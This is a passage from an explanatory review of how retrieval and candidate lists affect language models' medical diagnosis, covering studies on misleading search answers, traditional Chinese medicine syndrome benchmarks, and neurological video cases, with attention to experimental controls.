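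In the December 2026 version of the study, Kim and colleagues extended the evaluation to nine models and used three kinds of material they had not used to develop the repair: 2,374 exam questions from the same five sets, 1,278 published four-option cases from the JAMA Network's Clinical Challenges, and 2,019 records of dermatology consultations at two hospitals. The two strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3.5-27B, did no better with the repaired system than without retrieval.

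The dermatology records come closest to ordinary diagnosis. Each model was given the consultation note up to the doctor's assessment, without the photographs, and produced its own ranked differential. Because the records were private, they are unlikely to be in the models' training data, whereas the exam questions may be. Privacy rules also kept the records on the institution's own computers, so GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 could not be tested on them. The evidence that GPT-5.4 did not gain therefore comes only from exam questions and published cases.

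Each comparison of a model with and without the repair is controlled, because the model answers the same items both times. Stronger models benefited less, but this is an association, since the models differ in much more than strength. The pattern is still plausible, because a model that already knows the contents of a textbook has little to gain from reading a page of it, and the other passages can still make its answers worse.

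Retrieval can still help a strong model. GPT-5.2 improved greatly with retrieval in Lee and colleagues' test on rare cases, where the collection contained the report on which each question was based. Kim and colleagues recommend using a small set of test questions to decide whether a strong model should have retrieval at all. For a diagnostic system, those questions would need to include the rare or recent conditions that are the main reason for using retrieval.

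### Accurate statements that still mislead

The filter and the factuality score each assess one passage or statement at a time. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, argue that this is not enough, because an answer made up entirely of accurate statements from reputable sources can still mislead a patient through what it selects and what context it omits.

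Researchers tested two search engines that write answers with citations, Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, on 178 queries designed with advice from physicians. Some of the queries were about 13 diagnoses that are largely treated as controversial in the medical literature, including chronic Lyme disease and adrenal fatigue. When the query was just the name of the condition, the controversy appeared in every answer from both engines. When the query was about the condition's symptoms, the controversy appeared in only 56 percent of Google's answers and 69 percent of Perplexity's.

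The woman with sore joints could easily run into this problem if she searched for the symptoms of chronic Lyme disease. She might find fatigue and joint pain on the list, each with a good source. Even if everything on the list were true, she could wrongly conclude that doctors generally accept the diagnosis and that she fits it.

Other queries came in two versions, one asking why a medical procedure is safe and the other why it is dangerous. On average, only about 16 percent of the pages Google cited for either version appeared in both lists, compared with 31 percent for Perplexity. Even when the same page appeared in both, the engines used different parts of it. For example, the answer about danger used an article on double mastectomy for the risks of infection, bleeding and nerve damage, while the answer about safety used the same article for the reduction in cancer risk for people with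 certain genetic mutations.

When Wong and colleagues asked about complications of procedures, only 4 percent of Google's answers and 5 percent of Perplexity's included figures on how common the complications were. Few answers mentioned the procedure's benefits.

They trace these failures to a literal reading of the query. A person who searches for the symptoms of a disputed disease probably believes it exists, and a doctor would notice and respond to that belief. They also object to treating a source as a store of separate facts. One answer correctly reported that many patients choose a double mastectomy to keep cancer from returning, but the cited page made clear that, except for high-risk patients with particular mutations, the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery.

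Wong and colleagues consider the objection that a search engine should return what people ask for. Someone who asks about complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested context can be patronizing. They reply that people searching for health information tend to favor what confirms their beliefs, and that being well informed about health does not fully prevent this. Their reply is most convincing for simple facts, such as how often a complication occurs, which a search engine can add without guessing why someone is asking.

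The study is limited because GPT-4o classified the answers, with spot checks by the researchers, and the queries came from templates. No patients read the answers, so it measured how often the engines left out context, not how many people they misled.

Kim and colleagues' measures would catch some of these failures. An answer that left out the controversy over a diagnosis would lose points for completeness if the physician who wrote the reference answer had made the controversy a must-have statement, but it would lose none for factuality if every symptom it listed was correct. A list of complications without their frequencies could get full marks on both measures if the reference answer gave no frequencies either.

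The scores would also miss problems of wording and emphasis. Wong and colleagues found an answer that described a "significant" increase in undiagnosed diabetes where the source reported a rise from 10.3 to 11.6 percent. The rise was statistically significant, so an expert might well mark the statement true, but a patient could take it to mean a large increase. An answer that put an urgent warning in its last line would score the same for completeness as one that began with it.

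The audit also could not show when a model should have asked the patient for more information. Manes and colleagues chose questions that a doctor could answer without knowing the patient's history. They left out questions like whether an allergic reaction could be related to the patient's age, because the answer depended on facts missing from the question. The exam cases also supply the details needed to choose an answer. A reply to one of these queries that only asked a question would have contained none of the must-have statements and scored zero for completeness.

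## Choosing among similar syndromes in Chinese medicine

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Hou and Hu (2026), in *TCM-DiagCommit*, let a model request more of the patient's record or decline to diagnose. They also varied the candidate list to test what happens when the wrong candidates closely resemble the right one. The cases come from traditional Chinese medicine (TCM), in which practitioners choose a treatment to fit the patient's syndrome as well as the disease.

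### What counts as the correct syndrome

Practitioners call the step from findings to syndrome *bianzheng*, or syndrome differentiation. They look at the patient and the tongue, listen, smell, ask questions and feel the pulse, then decide which syndrome the findings indicate. For example, *Patient-Conditioned Dual Hypergraph Reasoning for Auditable Traditional Chinese Medicine Prescription Support* (Nie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) links a wiry pulse, a white tongue coating and upper-abdominal symptoms to liver-qi stagnation. One patient with chronic gastritis may have that syndrome, while another has stomach-yin deficiency and needs a different treatment.

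Choosing the wrong syndrome leads directly to unsuitable treatment, according to *Learning from Expert-Corrected Misdiagnoses* (2026), and the error usually becomes clear only after that treatment fails. Even then, a language model may not correct it. In the study's test cases, all consultations after a failed treatment, 44 percent of a model's new plans kept the direction that had already failed. Giving the model lessons from expert-corrected cases lowered this to 38 percent.

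An anti-CCP test can add independent evidence that the woman with sore joints has rheumatoid arthritis, but no comparable blood test can settle whether a patient has liver-qi stagnation. In Hou and Hu's evaluation, "correct" therefore means that the model chose the label a doctor had recorded.

Another doctor might have recorded a different syndrome for the same patient. Jacobson, Conboy and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental Studies of Inter-Rater Agreement in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, reviewed 21 studies in which practitioners examined the same people in person. In the nine studies that reported agreement between pairs of practitioners, it averaged 57 percent and ranged from 19 to 96 percent. Most of the 21 studies had serious flaws in method or reporting.

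*Consensus in Traditional Chinese Medical Diagnosis in Open Populations* (2019) describes the closest human parallel to choosing from a candidate list. At a teaching clinic in Sydney, two or three practitioners diagnosed each of 35 patients from a list of the clinic's 56 most frequent diagnoses. Agreement was only 23 percent, even though each practitioner could pick up to three diagnoses. Agreement is higher when the patients are more alike and the method is fixed. In Grant, Schnyer and colleagues' *Interrater Reliability of Chinese Medicine Diagnosis in People with Prediabetes* (2013), two practitioners using a validated instrument agreed on the main diagnosis for 70 percent of 27 people.

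Some tests partly allow for this, such as *A benchmark dataset for evaluating Syndrome Differentiation and Treatment* (2025), which scores secondary syndromes as well as the primary one. Hou and Hu grade against a single label, so some answers they count as wrong may be ones another practitioner would have given.

### Ten random candidates and ten similar ones

Hou and Hu took 1,834 cases from TCM-SD, a public collection of 54,152 clinical records with 148 syndrome labels. They set aside about half for development and reported results on the other 915. No label has more than ten cases in either half, so a model cannot score well by guessing the most common syndromes. They tested five recent general-purpose models from Chinese companies, using the same prompt and no special training.

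To find similar syndrome labels, Hou and Hu used records from outside the test. They profiled each label by the short runs of Chinese characters in its records, then compared the profiles by cosine similarity. Two syndromes count as similar if doctors described the patients in similar words. Anyone can reproduce this method, but it does not establish that practitioners confuse the two syndromes.

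Each model saw every patient's full record and chose from four lists for each patient. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's first choice matched the recorded label.

| Model | 10 random | 10 similar | 20 similar | All 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 65.5 | 34.4 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 65.9 | 34.9 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4 | 36.3 | 30.3 | 22.3 |
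| Mimo-v2.5-pro | 63.2 | 32.1 | 25.6 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 65.4 | 32.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Random guessing | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.7 |

The first two columns show the effect of similarity alone, because both lists have ten candidates. Every model scored 30 to 33 points lower when nine similar wrong labels replaced the nine random ones. Much of the success on the random lists must have come from ruling out syndromes that plainly did not fit the patient.

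The effect of length is harder to isolate. Accuracy fell another 5 to 7 points when the list grew from 10 similar labels to 20, and a further 5 to 11 when it grew to all 148. The shortest list presumably already contains the labels closest to the right one, so each extension adds less similar ones. The test has no list of 20 random labels, which would have shown the effect of length alone. Averaged over the five models, accuracy fell from 65 to 34 percent when the wrong labels became similar, and from 34 to 19 percent when the list then grew from 10 labels to 148. The first drop was twice as large in points, but each change cut accuracy nearly in half.

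Every list contained the recorded label, so the scores measure only how well the models chose from the candidates. They show how much a longer list reduces accuracy, but they cannot show how much it helps by including a syndrome that a shorter list would have missed. If a model chose from a search program's 20 candidates as accurately as these models did on average, which was 28 percent, the program's list would have to include the recorded label for at least 69 percent of patients to beat giving the model all 148 labels.

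A list from a real search would also contain different distractors, because a search returns labels that fit the patient's record, while Hou and Hu chose labels that resemble the right answer. The search's distractors could be harder to reject, as the highest-ranked irrelevant passages were in Amiraz and colleagues' experiments.

Guo and colleagues also found that extra options lowered accuracy in conventional medicine. On licensing-exam questions, average accuracy across all 17 models fell from 76.6 percent with one wrong option to 57.4 percent with four, although GPT-5.2 fell only from 95.5 to 90.5 percent. They drew the wrong options at random from those that came with each question and did not study how similar they were to the right answer. Their result supports the finding that longer lists of options lower accuracy, but it does not test the larger effect that Hou and Hu found for similarity.

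### Learning how a hospital uses its labels

The low scores might mean only that the records contain too little information to recover the label. Hou and Hu checked this by fine-tuning (further training) ZY-BERT, a much smaller language model built for TCM, on labeled records from the same collection. It chose the recorded label for 87.8 percent of patients when given ten random candidates, 61.3 percent when given 20 similar ones and 58.8 percent when given all 148.

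So the records do contain a usable signal. Once a model has learned the labels, adding another 128 candidates makes little difference, though similar candidates still matter. Comparing ZY-BERT with the five general models is unfair because it had seen many examples of how these doctors use each label, while the general models had only the names of the syndromes and whatever they had learned elsewhere.

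*Jingfang* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of gap in a larger test, with 8,699 cases covering 170 syndromes. Its two fine-tuned models gave the recorded syndrome in 81 and 82 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 30 percent for GPT-5.2. The cases were spread unevenly over the syndromes, so some of the advantage probably came from learning which labels are common. In Nie and colleagues' experiments on TCM-SD, where labels also kept their natural frequencies, a fine-tuned Chinese language model reached 80 percent accuracy but only 0.30 out of 1 on macro-F1, which gives rare syndromes as much weight as common ones.

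A model's diagnosis can differ from the one in the patient's record and still satisfy experts. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected reports on 60 real outpatient cases from 16 models and 60 practicing TCM physicians. Five senior specialists scored the reports on a five-point scale without knowing their source. The leading general models scored as high as the physicians or higher on choice of syndrome.

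The models also agreed with one another on the syndrome more than the physicians agreed among themselves, and models and physicians agreed particularly little. The models may have converged on one of several defensible readings, or they may share a tendency from similar training data. Despite their high marks, the models' reports were not fully reliable. In one kidney case, GPT-5 added atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that the physicians' reports did not mention.

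Part of the 30-point drop from random to similar candidates may reflect uncertainty in the labels rather than a failure to tell syndromes apart. A similar wrong label may be exactly what another practitioner would have recorded, whereas a random one is unlikely to be defensible. To find out how much of the drop this explains, researchers would need several practitioners to diagnose the same 915 cases. Many misses also seem to have been narrow, since with 20 similar candidates, each model ranked the recorded label second or third in 23 to 29 percent of all cases.

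### Complaint, history and examination

Hou and Hu also revealed each record in stages. The models first received the main complaint, then the history, and finally the examination, including the tongue and pulse where the doctor had recorded them. With 20 similar candidates, average accuracy rose from 19.2 percent with the complaint alone to 27.3 percent with the whole record. Individual models gained between 5.6 and 10.4 points.

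The added evidence changed a wrong first guess to the recorded label in 137 to 187 cases per model, but the net gain was only 51 to 95 cases. It must therefore also have turned at least 40 right answers into wrong ones in every model.

ZY-BERT used the same evidence far better. It started at 26.3 percent, rose to 56.1 percent with the history and reached 61.3 percent with the examination. The history evidently held a lot of information about the recorded label, but the general models used little of it. A system that asks questions therefore gains little from even a very informative answer if its model cannot connect that answer to the right diagnosis.

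### Four actions and what they cost

In the last part of the test, the model chose an action as well as a syndrome. It could commit to its diagnosis, acquire the next stage of the record, defer, or abstain because the evidence was insufficient or conflicting. Acquiring always revealed the stages in a fixed order, so the model could not choose what to ask.

Each case received a cost:

cost = 0.25 × (stages acquired) + 5 (if the model commits to a wrong label) + 1 (if it defers) + 1.5 (if it abstains)

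A model that acquires the whole record and then commits to an answer receives a penalty of 0.5 if it is right and 5.5 if it is wrong. The penalty for deferring immediately is 1. Hou and Hu chose these penalties for the test, not as estimates of harm to patients. A wrong label adds 5 whether it would have led to nearly the same treatment or to the opposite one.

The table shows the results with 20 similar candidates. All figures except cost are percentages of all 915 cases. The last two columns come from separate runs in which the model had only part of the record.

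| Model | Committed | Committed to a wrong label | Average cost | Committed on complaint alone | Committed on complaint and history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 85.7 | 64.4 | 3.65 | 9.2 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 84.0 | 62.2 | 3.61 | 1.2 | 45.4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 94.9 | 72.1 | 3.90 | 13.7 | 77.7 |
| Mimo-v2.5-pro | 95.7 | 74.3 | 4.06 | 6.2 | 81.2 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 97.3 | 74.2 | 4.00 | 4.2 | 70.2 |

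When the models committed to a diagnosis, each was wrong about three times in four. DeepSeek-v4-pro ended the most cases without a diagnosis, 16 percent, but this did not make its remaining answers more reliable. It was right in 26 percent of the cases where it committed, compared with 30 percent when it had to answer every case from the full record. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and many diagnoses came before the examination. Still, if the model had held back on the cases it was likely to get wrong, it should have done better on the rest.

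The last two columns show when the models became less cautious. With only the complaint, they nearly always waited or declined. Once they had the history, their commitment rates rose by 44 to 75 points, although even the full record raised no model's accuracy by more than about 10 points. Between 72 and 77 percent of the commitments made with the history were wrong. The models may have responded to how complete the record looked rather than how far it narrowed the list. That would be a form of premature closure that is harder to notice than guessing from a single complaint.

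A program that deferred every patient immediately would have helped nobody, but its average penalty would have been 1, about a quarter of the models' average. With these penalties, committing to a diagnosis beats deferring only when the chance of being right is above 80 percent, far above what any of the models achieved. The comparison doesn't depend much on the penalty of 5 for a wrong diagnosis, because each model would have beaten the program only if a wrong diagnosis carried a smaller penalty than a deferral. However, the prompt as Hou and Hu describe it warned against confident wrong answers but did not list the penalties.

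Models also tend not to decline in ordinary medicine, though this depends partly on how the option to decline is worded. When Guo and colleagues removed the right answer from the JAMA cases and offered "I need assistance" instead, GPT-5.2 chose it only 20 percent of the time, even less often than it had chosen "I don't know". When they offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" together, it expressed uncertainty in fewer than 1 percent of cases. A button marked "refer to a clinician" might well go unused for the same reason.

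### Retrieval from the right school of medicine

Candidate lists and retrieval can still help with syndromes. In Nie and colleagues' test on TCM-SD, the general model Qwen2.5 gave the recorded syndrome in 58.4 percent of cases alone, 74.3 percent with a list of candidate syndromes, and 78.2 percent with both the list and retrieved material. The list may help just by supplying the vocabulary, since a model without one can describe the right syndrome in words that match none of the labels. Hou and Hu's models always had a list, so their test could not show this benefit.

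In *TCM-DiffRAG*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain on the same collection, with all 148 labels as candidates. Qwen-plus, another general model, improved from 36.1 to 78.8 percent. Ordinary retrieval helped it little. They argue that syndrome questions require reasoning, whereas ordinary search matches superficially similar text.

Li and colleagues built a system that searches worked examples of reasoning. They first had a language model extract linked facts, such as which symptom belongs to which syndrome, from 580 TCM textbooks and casebooks to form a knowledge graph. For each of about 43,000 training records, a large model then wrote out the reasoning from the findings to the recorded syndrome, supported by passages from the books. The links in that reasoning formed a second knowledge graph. The researchers also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the same material.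 For a new patient, this smaller model breaks the case into a chain of linked statements, and the system searches the second graph for matching links. Qwen-plus then receives those links, with the reasoning they came from, and chooses a syndrome.

Most of the improvement probably comes from the training records. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 74 percent without retrieval, and the complete system added only about 5 points. The retrieved reasoning also came from the same collection of records as the test cases, so it would have carried the same doctors' labeling habits. Li and colleagues kept training and test records separate, so this is a legitimate way to build a tool for one hospital, but the results are weaker evidence that the tool would work at another.

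They also tested 5,012 outpatient cases from two hospitals whose diagnoses follow the Classical Formula school, a branch of TCM with its own approach to syndromes. Four general models chose the recorded syndrome from 42 candidates 3 to 7 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for random guessing. Ordinary retrieval brought no significant improvement, and the books contained little about this school's methods. Accuracy rose to 35 to 38 percent with a graph and a fine-tuned model that drew on about 20,000 of the school's cases.

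## When retrieved causes help a consultation and when they overrule a correct answer

Hou and Hu's models could ask for more of a patient's record, but could not choose which part came next. In *DYNAMICDX*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) let five models choose their own questions and tests. In some runs, each model started with a list of possible causes found by searching the medical literature. The lists usually contained the true cause, which the models had rarely produced on their own, but accuracy rose reliably for only two of the five.

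### Seventy-one patients on video

The 71 cases come from 66 published reports on neurological patients. Each case includes a video of the visible sign, such as a tremor, a drooping eyelid or sudden jerks. Each of the five models receives 32 still frames from a clip of at most 30 seconds. It writes all its yes-or-no questions in one turn and orders all its tests in the next, then reads the results and gives a diagnosis. Only its first-choice diagnosis counts. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, matches the questions and test orders to a chart fixed in advance, so that all five models draw on the same evidence about a patient.

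The questions had little effect on the outcome. The published reports contained answers to few of them, and in most runs more than three-quarters of the answers were "unknown". Li and colleagues reran the final step with parts from a consultation in which the model had not seen the video. Swapping in that consultation's test results lowered accuracy by 12 points, while swapping in its history lowered it by 0.3. So DynamicDx mainly tests how well a model chooses investigations, and it provides little evidence of how much a well-chosen question to a real patient helps.

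To retrieve candidate causes, DeepSeek turned the model's own description of the video into standard terms for signs, and a program used these to search Europe PMC, a free database of biomedical papers. DeepSeek then read the titles and the openings of the abstracts and named the disease each paper was about. The program added these names to the causes the model had suggested from the video alone. The model received only the combined list, without any passages explaining the diseases. The prompt described the list as the result of a literature search and stated that it might not contain the patient's cause and that most entries were wrong for this patient.

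For 24 of the 71 patients, the search had found the report the case came from. The main version of the experiment, called source-clean, removed those reports.

### Better coverage, smaller gains

The true cause was on 7.0 to 9.9 percent of the models' own lists and on 62.0 to 64.8 percent of the combined lists. The table shows the percentage of patients each model diagnosed correctly with no list and with each of three kinds of list.

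| Model | No list | Own list | Own list plus unrelated causes | Own list plus retrieved causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 46.5 | 52.1 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33.8 | 18.3 | 22.5 | 31.0 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 43.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 29.6 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 22.5 | 18.3 | 31.0 | 33.8 |
| Average | 30.1 | 27.0 | 31.8 | 39.7 |

With the list of retrieved causes, MiMo-v2.5 made 15 more correct diagnoses than it did without the list, and MiniMax-M3 made 11 more. Qwen3.8-flash made eight more, but the 95 percent interval for its gain had a lower bound of zero. GPT-5.6-luna made two more and Gemma-4-31B made two fewer, both well within the range of chance.

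On average, coverage rose by more than 50 points and accuracy by fewer than 10. Grading explains part of the difference, because a list could get credit for a broad category of disease that might not be specific enough as a final diagnosis. More importantly, the models did not have to choose from the list. GPT-5.6-luna diagnosed 46.5 percent of patients correctly without a list, although its initial guesses from the video had included the true cause in fewer than 10 percent of cases. It must have reached most of the correct diagnoses later, as answers and test results came in, and a list adds less when the model can find the answer without it.

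Retrieval can also make some correct diagnoses wrong even when a model gains on average, and the net figures don't show these losses. The width of the interval for GPT-5.6-luna implies that about 20 of its 71 diagnoses changed between right and wrong when it received the retrieved causes. Since the net gain was two, about 11 diagnoses would have become right and 9 wrong. For MiMo-v2.5, the same calculation gives about 20 gained and 5 lost. Some of these diagnoses might have changed on a second run anyway, so the retrieved causes may not have caused every loss.

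### Breadth and content

A list of retrieved causes shows the model its first guesses again, is long, and contains diseases that the literature links to the sign. Li and colleagues used two control lists to separate the effects of these features. One contained only the model's own suggestions. The other also included causes retrieved for a patient with a different kind of sign, cut to the same length as the real list.

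Giving the models their own lists of suggested causes lowered accuracy for three of the five, and Gemma-4-31B's correct diagnoses fell from 24 to 13. All five ordered fewer tests than with no list, so the lists may have narrowed their investigations too early. The prompt's wording may also have contributed. It presented these lists, like the others, as the result of a literature search in which most entries were wrong. It therefore cast doubt on any correct cause a model had suggested, without identifying the suggestion as the model's own. This condition does not show what happens when a model writes down a differential diagnosis and works from it.

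Adding unrelated causes to each model's own list raised average accuracy by 4.8 points, and replacing them with the retrieved causes raised it by another 7.9. A little under 40 percent of the improvement therefore came from having a longer list. But MiMo-v2.5 strongly affects these averages, since it gained nothing from the unrelated causes and 21 points from the retrieved ones. For the other four models, the unrelated causes account for about 60 percent of the improvement. Li and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy gain to how many causes were listed rather than which ones, which is a fair reading of the results for these four models.

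This conclusion depends on the baseline, though. The unrelated causes showed their largest gain over the model's own list, which had done harm. Compared with no list, they added 1.7 points on average, while the retrieved causes added 9.6. The unrelated causes accounted for 4 of the 15 points gained for MiniMax-M3 and 8 of the 11 for Qwen3.8-flash. A hospital deciding whether to switch retrieval on would start from no list, and for most of these models a long list of irrelevant diseases would not be worth adding.

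MiMo-v2.5 was the only model that was reliably more accurate with the retrieved causes than with the unrelated ones. For MiniMax-M3, the difference was 11 points, with an interval from −1 to 24, so the content of the retrieved causes could have made no difference or a large one. The unrelated lists may also have occasionally contained the right answer, because their causes were still diseases linked to neurological signs, and some diseases produce more than one sign.

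The tests that the models ordered give clearer evidence that the content of the retrieved causes matters. For each patient, Li and colleagues marked as decisive the results that supported the diagnosis or excluded an alternative. With their own lists, the models obtained an average of 19 percent of these results. Unrelated causes raised this to 22 percent and retrieved causes to 28 percent. The advantage of retrieved over unrelated causes was reliable for both MiMo-v2.5 and Qwen3.8-flash, even though Qwen3.8-flash's accuracy was nearly the same with either list.

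### A list that need not name the disease

The third control removed every record that named the patient's diagnosis or an accepted equivalent in its title or the opening of its abstract. This deleted 999 records across 41 patients and lowered average coverage from 64 to 50 percent. Average accuracy stayed at 39.7 percent, although MiMo-v2.5 fell from 43.7 to 38.0 percent and MiniMax-M3 rose from 40.8 to 49.3 percent. Both were still reliably more accurate with the list than without one. With no filtering, coverage was 68 percent and average accuracy was 39.2 percent.

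An 18-point range in coverage therefore made almost no difference to average accuracy. The retrieved causes probably helped more by suggesting tests than by naming the answer, since otherwise accuracy should have fallen with coverage. Different diseases probably often suggest the same test. For the 45-year-old woman with sore joints, a list with lupus but not rheumatoid arthritis might still prompt antibody tests that reveal the rheumatoid arthritis. If the model had to choose its diagnosis from that list, it could not answer rheumatoid arthritis.

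For one patient with myoclonus (sudden, brief jerks), the retrieved causes changed which tests the model ordered. Without retrieval, it ordered 18 investigations, including cultures, a drug screen and a head scan, but obtained none of the four decisive results. It wrongly diagnosed a functional disorder, in which symptoms do not come from structural damage to the nervous system. With the retrieved causes, it ordered 12 investigations, including an electrical recording of the muscles and a formal examination of eye movements. It obtained two of the decisive results, including bursts of muscle activity in time with the visible jerks, and correctly diagnosed myoclonus and loss of coordination following an infection.

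A fixed list of sensible tests can work almost as well as tests chosen for each patient. In a separate experiment on GPT-5.6-luna, Li and colleagues replaced the model's orders with the same ten routine items for every patient, including muscle tone, eye movements, common blood tests and a brain scan. Accuracy was 42 percent, compared with 44 percent when the model chose ten tests for each patient and 25 percent with ten random tests. Two blinded clinicians gave the checklist and the model's choices almost the same score. The model chose tests clearly better than chance, but it did not show much skill in fitting them to the patient.

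### When the decisive results are supplied

Li and colleagues also tried giving each model the decisive tests and their results, along with the video and history, instead of having it order tests itself. Accuracy rose by 39 to 59 points, to between 73.2 and 93.0 percent, depending on the model. No retrieved list helped nearly as much. The models evidently had the medical knowledge to diagnose most of these patients once the prompt included the right evidence.

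This result is an upper limit that a better test-ordering system might not reach. People who knew the diagnosis had picked the decisive test results, so the selection was a strong hint. It also left out everything irrelevant, whereas a model that has ordered ten tests has to identify which one matters.

In ordinary consultations, without a list, the five models missed the diagnosis about half the time even when they had some decisive evidence. They obtained at least one decisive result in 188 of 355 consultations and reached the right diagnosis in 97 of those. In the 167 consultations where they obtained none, they were right only 10 times. In some of the failures with decisive evidence, the model may have needed a second decisive result that it never ordered. Others were presumably errors of interpretation.

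*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) separated the choice of evidence from its amount. It used text cases that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, could diagnose from the complete record. When the model had to request evidence one piece at a time, it was right in 33.1 percent of 181 cases after three requests. In the other condition, the model first read the whole case except the diagnosis and picked the most useful facts. A fresh run of the model, given only the top three facts, was right in 73.5 percent of cases.

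Some of that gap arose because requests repeated earlier ones or found nothing, so three requests produced only about two new facts. Ling therefore limited the facts chosen in hindsight to the same number in each case. They still gave 63 percent accuracy, 30 points more than the facts the model had requested. As in DynamicDx, whoever chooses the facts has seen results that a doctor would not yet have. But the comparison at equal numbers shows that the models were not requesting the useful facts, and that requesting more facts of the same kind would be an inefficient remedy.

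### Partly synthetic charts and a small sample

Case reports list only the tests that the doctors ran. If a chart contained nothing else, the mere presence of a test result would be a clue to the diagnosis. Li and colleagues filled the gaps with values expected in a patient with the known condition. Annotators wrote some of these values, and DeepSeek, which was given the diagnosis, wrote the rest. Of the 6,398 chart entries, only 426 came from the reports. Most of the invented entries were "normal" or "not performed", but 1,086 contained a more specific finding and could reveal the diagnosis.

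When they replaced those 1,086 values with neutral ones and reran the final step, average accuracy fell from 29 to 19 percent without a list and from 40 to 30 percent with retrieved causes. Accuracy barely changed when the decisive results were supplied. The synthetic values had therefore raised accuracy in ordinary consultations by about ten points, but the advantage of retrieval stayed at 10 to 11 points.

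The sample is a more serious limit on the comparisons. With 71 patients, each diagnosis changes a score by 1.4 points, and most intervals extend 10 points or more on either side. The experiment could hardly have detected a 5-point benefit, which would matter in a clinic. Published cases are also unusual, and some may have been in the models' training data. Retrieval added 14 points for the 37 patients in reports from 2025 and 2026 but only 2 for the 17 in reports from 2022 or earlier. This is consistent with retrieval helping most where a model's own knowledge is weakest, but the groups are too small to establish it.

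DeepSeek graded the diagnoses, but this is a lesser worry because a human reviewer who did not know which experimental condition each diagnosis came from found nearly the same gains, 21 points for MiMo-v2.5 and 14 for MiniMax-M3.

### A correct classifier and a cited wrong answer

In DynamicDx, the retrieved names came with a warning that most were wrong. Another experiment of September 2026 instead required a model to base its differential on retrieved text. The researchers built a network of related blood measurements for each of 103 diseases and used it to simulate how the measurements would change over time. A neural network classifier trained to name the disease from these changes was right about 94 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a small and by then old OpenAI model, then wrote a differential using a description of which values were rising or falling and a collection of just 19 disease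 patterns based on British clinical guidance.

Of 100 sampled cases, 96 gave output that a program could read. The classifier named the right disease in 88 of these (91.7 percent), but the written differential included it in only 69 (71.9 percent). So in at least 19 cases, the system identified the disease correctly and then left it out of the text shown to the reader. The classifier's answer alone would have been more accurate than the whole differential, even though a differential can list several diseases.

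One of the simulated patients had polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disease that causes pain and stiffness around the shoulders and hips. The classifier correctly identified the disease from the simulated pattern. The language model had a harder task, because a blood count in polymyalgia rheumatica shows mostly general signs of inflammation, if any, and a description of rising and falling values would fit many other diseases. The retrieved text favoured one of those diseases, and the written answer gave it in place of the classifier's correct diagnosis.

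This kind of error is likely because the collection has only 19 patterns for 103 diseases. A search returns the closest pattern even if none describes the patient's disease. That pattern will often describe a similar disease instead, and an instruction to rely on the evidence then steers the model away from the right answer. The researchers warn that plausible but wrong patterns could dominate the text.

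The model cited evidence in 94 of the 96 cases (97.9 percent), but 27 of its differentials omitted the true disease. Since only two answers lacked a citation, at least 25 cited evidence for a differential that did not contain the right diagnosis. The citation rate measures only whether an answer has a source, so a faithful summary of a page about the wrong disease, such as the polymyalgia rheumatica answer, can count as a success.

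A separate score for how well the evidence supported the text did no better. It was almost identical whether the classifier had been right or wrong, while the score for the diagnosis was about a point higher, out of five, when the classifier had been right. This comparison is weak because the classifier was wrong in only eight of the cases and a single language model gave all the scores. The counts of citations and missing diagnoses don't depend on this comparison.

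The gap between 92 and 72 percent probably overstates how much damage the retrieved text did. The classifier was trained on simulated patients and tested on others from the same equations, whereas the language model had to match those artificial patterns to descriptions of real disease. It might have missed many of the diagnoses even without the retrieved text. To find out, the researchers would need to have the same model write each differential again without that text.

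### Four versions of the same consultation

A fair test of a candidate list runs each consultation four times: with no list, with the model's own list, with an unrelated list and with the retrieved list. The unrelated and retrieved lists must be the same length. Suppose the model's own list for a woman with sore joints is rheumatoid arthritis, lupus and osteoarthritis, and the search adds hepatitis, parvovirus and three other causes of joint pain. The unrelated list would keep the first three and add five causes of, for example, sudden hearing loss. If the model does equally well with both longer lists, the search has contributed nothing specific to her symptoms. If it also does better with them than with no list, the extra length may simply be making it consider more possibilities.

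It is easy to make the irrelevant control text too short. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a test on legal questions from Bangladesh, the control text was at first about a quarter as long as the retrieved text, so any harm from a longer prompt would have looked like harm from the retrieved law. The researchers rebuilt the control to a median of 2,000 characters, against 2,002 for the retrieved text.

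Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, show how much a length-matched control can change the interpretation of a drop in accuracy. They gave two small models general-knowledge questions with one passage containing the answer. One of the models, Phi-2, gave exactly the right answer 52.5 percent of the time with that passage alone and 24.5 percent after they added 19 high-ranking passages without the answer. When they replaced 15 of the 19 with low-ranking passages of the same length, accuracy rose only to 30.5 percent. Much of the remaining loss may have come from the amount of text rather than from misleading content, although four of the high-ranking passages were still in the prompt.

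The prompt should also introduce every list in the same way, and truthfully. DynamicDx met the first condition but not the second, and a model may treat its own guesses differently when the prompt identifies them as such. Researchers should check how often the unrelated list happens to contain the true disease. An unrelated list is also easy to reject, as the random syndromes were for Hou and Hu's models, so outperforming it shows little. A list that omits the true disease but includes others that closely resemble it would show how often the model changes a correct answer to a similar but wrong one.

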